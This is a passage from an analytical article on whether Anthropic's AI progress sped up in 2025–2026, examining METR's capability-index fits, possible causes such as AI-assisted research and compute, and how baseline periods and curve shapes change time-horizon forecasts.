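
The Opus line largely removes the effect of the switch to a larger kind of model. It includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they had no Opus counterpart. If size alone explained the frontier's gain, Opus models should have stayed on their earlier trend, as Opus 4.7 did. Instead, they later rose at 34.8 points a year, about 2.3 times the earlier pace on METR's graph.

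That pace probably can't last. The Opus models are catching up with the Mythos models, whose trend dprkay puts at only 27 to 29 points a year. In April, Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7. At these rates, a gap of that size closes in seven to nine months, after which the Opus line has to flatten or the Mythos line has to steepen. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been using Mythos models to train the smaller ones, which would make part of the rise a temporary catch-up. This would not explain everything, since Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

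The refits with a jump are the most serious alternative to METR's single change of slope. They match the graph well and agree with dprkay's expectation that Mythos Preview brought a substantial jump, followed by moderately faster progress. dprkay finds it hard to leave the jump out because Mythos Preview was so much better than the later Opus 4.7.

A good match is expected, though, because a line that can jump as well as change slope has one more adjustable quantity. With 15 frontier models, the extra quantity improves BIC only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than about 17%. dprkay judges the lines by eye, without such a comparison or uncertainty intervals for the slopes.

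The data may not yet be enough to distinguish a jump followed by faster growth from a change of slope alone. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a 6-point jump in April followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace would put a model about 10.7 points above the old line in October. A change of slope alone would put it 14 points above. The difference of about 3 points is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical AECI score. Both results are well above the 6 points expected from a jump alone.

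Different baselines may also explain part of the difference between 1.63 and 1.9. METR's earlier period ends in October 2025, while dprkay's covers the whole period before Mythos. If the pace had already increased with Opus 4.5, dprkay's baseline includes part of the surge, which lowers the ratio, as a late breakpoint did in the invented series.

Both refitted ratios, 1.63 and 1.69, are inside METR's interval, so METR and the reader, dprkay, disagree more about when the speed-up happened than about its size. dprkay suspects that the current pace is around twice the old one, as METR says, but that it was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. In that case, the trend would consist of several straight pieces, each steeper than the last. A straight line on the AECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons, so horizons would be growing faster than exponentially.

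dprkay also takes seriously the possibility that the pattern is noise. The error bars on the graph are large, and people who already expect acceleration may be too ready to see it in a few high scores. The index may also have a tendency to form straight lines, because benchmark designers respond to new models and developers respond to new benchmarks. These are reasons to be careful about the exact shape of the trend. They don't favour a single jump over a faster pace, since noise could obscure either.

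### Was the old pace unusually slow?

A slope ratio can be high because the later slope is steep or because the earlier one was shallow. METR warns that it may be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low for reasons that no longer apply.

The effect on the ratio could be substantial. A later slope of 29 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier slope of 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was really 20 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.45, and if it was 22, to 1.3, the bottom of METR's broader range. The recent gains would be just as large, but more of them would be a return to normal, so a forecaster should be less confident of another speed-up.

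Anthropic's position relative to its competitors gives some support to this concern. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public ECI and might simply have caught up. Ramez Naam, an analyst sceptical of rapid-acceleration forecasts, converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale and found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry-wide trend. Claude models had usually been well behind OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview put them slightly ahead.

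The conversion between the two indices is open to doubt because few tests and models connect them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether it meant anything. thezvi thought it was meaningful but drew a different conclusion, arguing that if the ECI had always placed Claude models too low because of their particular weaknesses, a Claude model that no longer scored low was itself a sign that Anthropic's trend had changed.

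Any change at the public frontier is less clear. Record scores there rose about 1.4 times as fast after November 2025 as in the preceding year or so, a difference that chance could explain (see the previous section). That comparison ends in June 2026 and leaves out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate, so it is consistent both with Anthropic catching up and with a wider speed-up that had not yet reached public models.

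METR's broader judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 onwards, which leaves out nearly all of the slow year after GPT-4. Its baseline therefore comes from a time when the public frontier was already improving quickly. Anthropic could still have been improving more slowly than its competitors during those months, which would make the baseline slow despite the 2024 start date.

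METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates appear to have increased further in the most recent data, and if so, an average over the whole year understates the current pace. This agrees with dprkay's suspicion that the pace was lower for much of 2026 and then rose. METR adds that automating more research could speed up progress again, though that concerns the future more than the slope already measured.

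### Does the index measure the right thing?

The AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which METR lists as one reason the estimated acceleration may be too high. If Anthropic's models have improved mainly at such tasks, their broader abilities may have improved by less than the slope ratio suggests. But METR also found evidence that AECI growth has at times understated growth in real-world impact, so the direction of the error isn't clear.

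Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the sceptical case using data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks models can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts predict. The length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend implied.

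This is a good reason not to translate 29 AECI points a year directly into practical research ability. It is less relevant to whether Anthropic's gains were a jump or a faster trend, which depends on how Anthropic's own scores changed over time. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A similar series for Anthropic's real research tasks would show whether the bend in the AECI also appears outside benchmarks.

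### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's first public response came from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He didn't give a slope ratio or discuss whether Mythos Preview was a jump.

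McCandlish promised a separate report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress and of where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. It treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration", so a ratio of 1.6 could have different consequences from a ratio of 2.

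According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a lower, early-warning threshold by mid-July. The AECI fit alone can't confirm Cotra's view, because its interval extends from well below 2 to above it.

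## Can a fitted trend show what caused a surge?

A fitted trend can show that progress sped up and roughly when, but not why. Several things that improve AI models often change in the same few months, and scores alone can't separate their effects. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the use of AI in its research, based on internal evidence rather than the shape of the trend. Outside evidence makes that explanation plausible for mid-2026, but less so for late 2025, when the faster pace began.

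### How compute can take the credit

Analysts often try to explain capability scores by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped path both as compute grows and as time passes. The effect of compute is therefore hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over the same years. A regression of scores on compute estimates how many points scores rise for each tenfold increase in compute. If another cause rose alongside compute and the analyst leaves it out, that estimate includes part of the other cause's effect.

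Suppose a developer releases eight models at half-year intervals, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points to a model's score. Compute grows about threefold a year for two years, then tenfold a year. From the sixth model on, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research together add another 4 points every half-year. The table compares a line fitted to all eight models with a line fitted to only the first five. The second line is used to predict the last three models' scores from their actual compute.

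| Years | Tenfold increases in compute | Score | Fit to all eight | Residual | Fit to first five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 97.7 | +2.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 104 | 103.0 | +1.0 | 104 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 108 | 108.2 | −0.2 | 108 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 112 | 113.5 | −1.5 | 112 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 116 | 118.7 | −2.7 | 116 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 128 | 129.2 | −1.2 | 124 | +4 |
| 3 | 2 | 140 | 139.6 | +0.4 | 132 | +8 |
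| 3.5 | 2.5 | 152 | 150.1 | +1.9 | 140 | +12 |

The line through all eight models has a coefficient of 21 points and accounts for 99% of the variation in the scores. The last model is only 1.9 points above it, so compute seems to explain the surge almost completely. In fact, the other causes contributed 12 points to that model's score. The coefficient is too high by

slope from regressing the omitted contribution on compute = 5.0 points per tenfold increase

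where the omitted contribution is 0 for the first five models and then 4, 8 and 12.

The line through the first five models recovers the true 16 points and leaves the full gap of 12. Using actual compute matters because the old trend over time would predict a score of 128 for the last model, which is 24 points too low, and half of that shortfall is due to faster growth in compute.

The gap still doesn't show what caused the surge. If reinforcement learning added 3 of the 4 points every half-year and AI-assisted research added 1, the scores would be the same as if the shares were reversed. With real models, the early coefficient also includes more than the effect of compute, because training methods were improving then too. The comparison tests whether the usual relationship between compute and capability changed. It extends that relationship beyond the range of the early data and requires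 compute figures that developers often keep secret.

The 2024 speed-up has the same problem. According to Epoch AI, it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and within the same few months developers began scaling up inference compute (the calculation a model does when answering), using more reinforcement learning and training models to write out their reasoning. The split between reasoning and other models fits the scores well but doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

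### Why detrending both series does not help

In the invented data, detrending both the scores and compute, then regressing one set of residuals on the other, makes the error worse. Detrending prevents two series from seeming related only because both grew steadily, but here it raises the coefficient to 32, twice the true value, even though the fit is perfect.

Detrending both series gives the same compute coefficient as adding time to the original regression. With t in half-years and x in tenfold increases in compute, the result is

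score = 100 − 4t + 32x

which reproduces all eight scores exactly. Taken literally, it means that capability would fall by 8 points a year if compute stopped growing.

Detrending removes the steady growth, including growth from the first two years, when compute was the only cause. It leaves mostly the bend, where compute and the other causes all turned upwards at the same time. Regressing the change in score on the change in compute also gives 32, for the same reason.

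Detrending helps if the omitted cause grows steadily while compute growth speeds up and slows down independently, but not if the omitted cause is part of the surge.

### What METR concluded about the cause

METR could examine causes more directly because Anthropic gave it internal data. In its report, as quoted by thezvi, METR is confident that the speed-up in Anthropic's progress "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Compute growing at its old rate could still explain why scores kept rising, though not easily why they began to rise faster.

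METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to Anthropic's extensive use of AI in research and development. Infobae gives METR's estimate as around 80%, with high uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then without AI assistance Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and The Indian Express reports METR's finding that AI's contribution grew over time.

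METR had data on training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR got from this evidence to its estimate. This makes the cause harder to verify than the speed-up itself, for which METR at least published a graph.

The most striking public evidence comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. A 2025 METR study gives another reason for caution, since the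 software developers in it thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not settle the effect on research, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested the rough formula

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute unchanged, a twelvefold increase in effective labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is more than the speed-up METR found. Anthropic's assumptions in April imply a much weaker effect. The Mythos Preview system card reported a typical productivity gain of about fourfold and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in labour, the exponent on labour is about 0.19, and a twelvefold gain would make progress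 only 1.6 times as fast. The same survey answer can therefore imply very different effects on progress.

### How much of AI's share is really compute?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's estimate for AI may include the effect of additional research compute, which researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the finished model. METR's confidence about training compute therefore doesn't rule out research compute as a cause.

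If AI makes researchers twice as productive, Anthropic also has a strong incentive to double the compute for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both doubles the pace of progress, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%. The remaining 20% is due to other causes, as before.

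Whether this contradicts METR depends on the question being asked. Under the formula, doubling only effective labour would have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.46 times the old one, and doubling only research compute would have raised it to 1.37 times. But if Anthropic expanded compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it would have doubled neither without AI, and AI is the ultimate cause of the whole doubling in pace. This last answer fits the question of what would happen without AI assistance, while the 1.46 figure is more relevant to what a limit on research compute would achieve.

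Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives and the formula, not from measured spending. For labour to account for 80% of the combined gain, research compute would have to grow by a factor of only 1.24 when effective labour doubles. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli thinks so small a response is implausible a year into the speed-up. The summary also notes an important weakness in the calculation, which assumes that additional compute always costs the same. Anthropic may have to take compute from training or from paying customers. If the cost of doing so rises as it takes more, Anthropic would expand research compute by less, and AI's share of the gain would be higher.

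### What the increase in code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, asked how much more useful work this implied. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

The simplest version of his model assumes that

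research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the guesses he collected. He also assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, that AI doesn't speed up any other work and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Eight times the code then makes each researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive.

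The estimate depends little on whether extra code is useful without more of the other work. If coding and other work are fairly strong complements, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To produce eight times the code, they would then have needed AI to speed up coding 23-fold, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers would spend much more time coding, so a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough. Overall productivity rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. When Kwa instead assumed that AI helps less with important code than with routine code, he got a range of 2.33 to 2.66.

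The weakest assumption is the one about the value of a line of code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI, although the uncertainty was large. If Anthropic's code grew longer by the same factor without doing more, the real increase was 4.4-fold and productivity rose by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, or code too much because they enjoy doing it with AI. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. If AI sped up other work by a factor of 1.3, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

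Kwa's central estimate is that each researcher is about 2.5 times as productive, which by Greenblatt's formula makes overall progress 1.65 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require each researcher to be about 3.5 times as productive. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress, even though individual researchers had become much more productive.

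### Was AI assistance early enough?

If AI assistance caused the speed-up, its effects should have appeared by the time progress sped up. Kwa's note includes code output for earlier quarters, which allows a rough check. The last two columns of the table apply his simplest model and then Greenblatt's formula, with research compute held constant.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher productivity | Pace of progress |
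|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.58 times | 1.29 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.41 times | 1.62 times |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |

METR's fitted line rises at 1.9 times the earlier pace from October 2025. AI assistance would account for about a third of the extra pace in the first of these quarters (0.29 of 0.9) and about 86% in the last. This agrees well with METR's view that AI's share grew and that other causes mattered in late 2025, but the agreement is partly luck. If the code was inflated by a factor of 1.83 throughout, the shares fall to about a tenth and 56%.

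The first share is probably too high. Faster research takes time to produce a better model, so models from late 2025 mostly reflect work from earlier in the year. Anthropic's staff were also already using AI during METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, so the increase compared with that period is smaller than the increase compared with 2021–2024.

The Mythos Preview system card attributed the gains that Anthropic could identify to human research. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that earlier models had not helped significantly, but it withheld the details from the public as too sensitive. If this account is right, AI assistance didn't cause the rise that first drew attention to the trend, although it may have sustained the faster pace afterwards.

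### Did large-scale reinforcement learning arrive late at Anthropic?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the late-2025 break by comparing laboratories. The 2024 speed-up at the public frontier was mainly OpenAI's, while Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Both speed-ups may have come from one change that reached the companies at different times, and large-scale reinforcement learning is the natural candidate. If so, Anthropic sped up by adopting at scale what OpenAI had adopted earlier, and AI-assisted research needn't have contributed much.

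The two breaks are similar in size, at 1.85 for the public frontier and 1.9 for Anthropic. But the frontier series can hide differences between companies, because it follows whichever one is ahead. If a company that was behind adopted a new method later than the first company did, the series would show only the break from the first adoption.

Public scores up to June 2026 are consistent with this explanation. Claude 3 Opus held the record with 126.6 in February 2024, and Claude Fable 5 held it with 162.5 in June 2026, so Anthropic and the frontier both gained about 16 points a year on average over that period. Claude models were usually behind the frontier between those dates, so Anthropic must have progressed more slowly than the frontier at first and faster later.

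The explanation also implies that growth will slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth in time horizons will do so in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold at little cost, but one that already spends half its budget on it can't. If Anthropic started later, its faster pace might also end later.

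Timing is a problem for this explanation too. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the first use of the method can't explain a break in October. Anthropic would have to have greatly scaled up reinforcement learning several months later, and it hasn't published figures that would show this. METR had access to compute data for many areas of training and ruled out faster scaling of training compute, which makes such an increase less likely to be the main cause. Compute could still have shifted from one kind of training to another, or reinforcement learning methods could have improved.

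A late start also doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic's progress would become faster than everyone else's. If its pace on the public scale also rose 1.9-fold in October 2025, the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 imply about 12 points a year before the change and 24 after it. The frontier's pace since September 2024 has been about 14. Catching up could account for a temporary difference, but Anthropic had caught up by June 2026, and its unreleased models kept improving quickly after that. (Only the AECI covers those models, so a direct comparison with other companies isn't possible.)

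METR's conclusions allow for part of nostalgebraist's argument. Besides the other causes in late 2025 and the possibly slow baseline, METR says it may have given too little weight to factors other than AI, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German. So the two accounts are compatible for late 2025 and differ mainly on what kept the pace high in 2026.

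### Was Mythos Preview simply a larger model?

The larger size of Mythos Preview could explain part of the early gain. The simplest explanation of this kind would be an unusually sharp increase in training compute, but outside estimates don't clearly support one. Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos Preview took around 10^27 operations, which is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute would predict for a leading model at that time. But he based that guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. And if Anthropic had previously been below the industry trend, reaching it would still have been a sharp increase for the company.

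METR's internal data are better evidence on this point, and they count against the idea that faster growth in training compute explains the whole year. They fit better with the narrower claim that Anthropic's researchers found a way to get more out of a large model, which would be consistent with the company's statement that human research was responsible. Either way, model size doesn't explain why later models kept improving quickly.

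### What could separate the explanations?

An analyst could use similar companies as a comparison group, subtracting the change in their pace of improvement from the change in Anthropic's over the same period. This removes the effects of causes that influenced every company equally, such as new benchmarks that happened to suit recent models. If only Anthropic sped up in late 2025, a cause specific to the company, such as late reinforcement learning, would be more likely.

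AI assistance is harder to isolate in this way because Anthropic's competitors use it too. If AI sped up research equally at every company, the subtraction would remove its effect, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that it had none. The comparison works only if companies began relying on AI at different times or to different degrees. It also requires scores for unreleased models from every company, since Anthropic's recent gains came partly from such models.

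More direct measures of research could help identify the cause of a surge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how much AI research AI performs and on how companies allocate their compute. Data on compute allocation would help to test Tadepalli's argument, because they could show whether research compute rose along with productivity. Data on how much research AI performs would not measure how much faster the results arrive.

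It would be better to measure results, such as how much compute Anthropic needs to reach a fixed level of capability. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public can't examine how it changed from quarter to quarter. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing for METR, looked for signs that discoveries had sped up in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records don't depend on benchmark scores, but they reflect many people's use of AI, so they are weak evidence about one company's research.

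The cleanest test would be to have some teams work without AI and compare their progress with that of other teams. METR tried this with software developers, but so many of them preferred to use AI that it could no longer run a randomised trial. A company competing to build better models would have even more to lose by making its researchers work without AI.

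## How much do the period and shape of the fit change a forecast?

The choice of baseline period can move a forecast by about a year, even when the threshold is only a few doublings away. The shape of the curve matters less for thresholds that close, but it can move forecasts for distant ones by several years. Forecasts about everyday research work may depend even more on how well benchmark tasks represent it.

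### One threshold, three periods

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate when a model will have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The forecaster uses METR's doubling times from January 2026, which are 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 since 2023 and 88.6 since 2024. The forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which METR (2026) estimated in a March post to have a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167/11.98), or 3.8 doublings.

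The last column of the table starts instead from the previous Opus model, Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file, lists its horizon as about 4.9 hours.

| Baseline period | Days for 3.8 doublings | Forecast from Opus 4.6 | Forecast from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 747 | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 497 | June 2027 | September 2027 |
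| Since 2024 | 337 | January 2027 | February 2027 |

These dates are an illustration, not a serious forecast. Each starts from a single noisy score, and that score includes METR's March 2026 correction, while the doubling times predate it. Metavert gives Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that range puts the date anywhere from August 2026 to November 2027. The doubling time since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which shifts the June 2027 date to between March and October.

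A forecast that uses an old slope can also include a surge if it starts from a recent model. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 1.3 doublings longer. The fastest of the three trends predicts only 0.8 doublings over that period. A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.6 and uses the doubling time since 2019 therefore assumes that the recent gain will last but that growth will return to its slower long-run pace.

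### How one forecast turned out

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made in early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster allowed for a possible speed-up by choosing a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. That median was still much closer to the long-run trend than to the trend since 2024, which would have implied about 115 hours.

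Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Starting from that measurement, even the 196-day doubling time gives 38 hours by the end of 2026, almost the top of the forecaster's range.

METR's November update allows a rough check of all three trends. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Extending the three trends from Opus 4.6 to September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, gives 25, 36 and 62 hours. The 36-hour forecast, from the trend since 2023, is closest to a 40-hour week. But "about a work week" is a rounded, second-hand figure, and METR had added new tasks by then.

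Faisal also gives a new doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to a month by April 2027, between the two earlier dates in the first table.

### Measurement changes the slope too

METR's larger task set cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. It lowered the estimated horizons of early GPT-4 versions and raised those of recent models, including o3 (by 29%) and Opus 4.5 (by 11%). In the example that starts from Opus 4.6, using the old task set's slopes would move the forecast from June to October 2027 for the fit since 2023, and from January to March 2027 for the fit since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new slopes describe slightly different things.

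The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it kept their old scores. With those scores fixed, the lower scores for GPT-4 and the higher ones for later models mostly made the trend more curved and had little effect on its overall slope. METR noticed that the points fitted a straight line slightly less well than before.

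The March correction had the opposite effect. METR's calculation had penalized steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task for a strong model and at a shorter task for a weak one, so the penalty overstated strong models' horizons, understated weak models' horizons, and exaggerated growth. METR says that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

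Cutting a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. METR's January horizons grew by 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, so losing a third of a doubling at the recent end would slow the growth by about 5%. The same change would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 138 and delay the month-long horizon by four weeks. The correction mattered much less than the new tasks.

Other reasonable choices would also lower the newest scores. The S-shaped curve is sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, because it predicts that a strong model will almost never fail them. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell despite the better results because they let the curve drop more steeply as tasks get longer.

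Human task times are also noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of the true time, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest task times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the scale. The next table shows how three adjustments would change the forecast if the doubling time stayed at 131 days.

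| Treatment of the data | Opus 4.6's horizon | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min | June 2027 |
| Adjusted for noise in task times | 7 h 38 min | September 2027 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | September 2027 |
| Both adjustments | 5 h 20 min | November 2027 |

The noise adjustment is very uncertain. METR added extra noise to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times without noise. The result for private tasks depends mostly on a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those public tasks.

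Keeping the slope fixed probably makes these delays too short. METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so a full adjustment would lower only the newest scores, which would also make the trend shallower.

### Which date does a model get?

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, about four months later. METR dates models by their public release, and on that date o3 was already above the long-run trend. Dating it to the announcement would put it another 50% above the line, because the 196-day trend rises by that much in that time. On the 89-day trend, the difference would be a factor of 2.5.

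Using the earlier date for o3 could also make the next few months look disappointing. One critic compared o3's horizon of about 90 minutes with the roughly 40 minutes of o1, which OpenAI had announced 98 days before o3. At that pace, the best public model should have had a horizon of 4.6 hours by early May 2025, but none had a horizon near that length. Progress could therefore look ahead of schedule or behind it, depending on which date was used for o3.

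Two models are too few for a trend, however, and the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December seems to have differed from the one METR tested. The critic later partly withdrew the argument after finding that o3 was close to the trend once GPT-2 and GPT-3 were left out. Dating every model the same way avoids most of the problem, because moving all the dates by a similar amount hardly changes the slope.

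### If each doubling is faster than the last

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a forecasting model that allows for faster-than-exponential growth. The model has a parameter, d, that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Growth is exponential when d is 1, and doublings keep getting easier when d is below 1.

In a simplified version, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If the first takes T days, then n doublings take

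T × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

The table starts from Opus 4.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes 131 days.

| Horizon | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | June 2027 | April 2027 | March 2027 |
| One year of work | September 2028 | February 2028 | October 2027 |
| 125 years of work | March 2031 | March 2029 | April 2028 |

Changing d moves the forecast date for a horizon of one month of work by at most three months, less than changing the baseline period does. For a horizon of 125 years, it moves the date by almost three years. When d is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) days in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in July 2030 if d is 0.92 and in June 2028 if d is 0.85.

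The full model is just as sensitive to d. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1, with the other default settings unchanged, moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of parameters, chosen to match a 2027 scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

There is a reason to expect d to fall below 1 eventually. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) grants that there is a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. METR adds that there is little data on how much faster.

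The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job completely independently. None of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person, so results on them don't show which is right.

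### Similar fits, different futures

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. Its statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. All four shapes fitted about equally well but gave widely different forecasts, so existing data can't show which shape is right.

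| Growth in time horizon | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law in the logarithm | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
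| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that the fitted curve has the correct shape and that human task times are exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed the analyst's initial range for that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that including scores going back to GPT-2 should narrow the choice of shape, and guessed that an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When the analyst added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. All of them fitted poorly around a bend in the data near mid-2024.

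The exponential here doubles every 4.3 months, the same pace as METR's trend since 2023, but it gives a date 15 months later than the first table's June 2027. The difference must come from the starting level or from the number of hours counted as a month. For example, using 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours would add two doublings, or nine months.

### Has growth already started to level off?

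Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are also compatible with a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, to the horizons of 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, when growth starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found an inflection point far in the future.

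The scale of the fit probably explains much of this disagreement. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, so a miss of 20 minutes counts the same for a model with a 30-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon. The few longest horizons therefore largely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same at any length.

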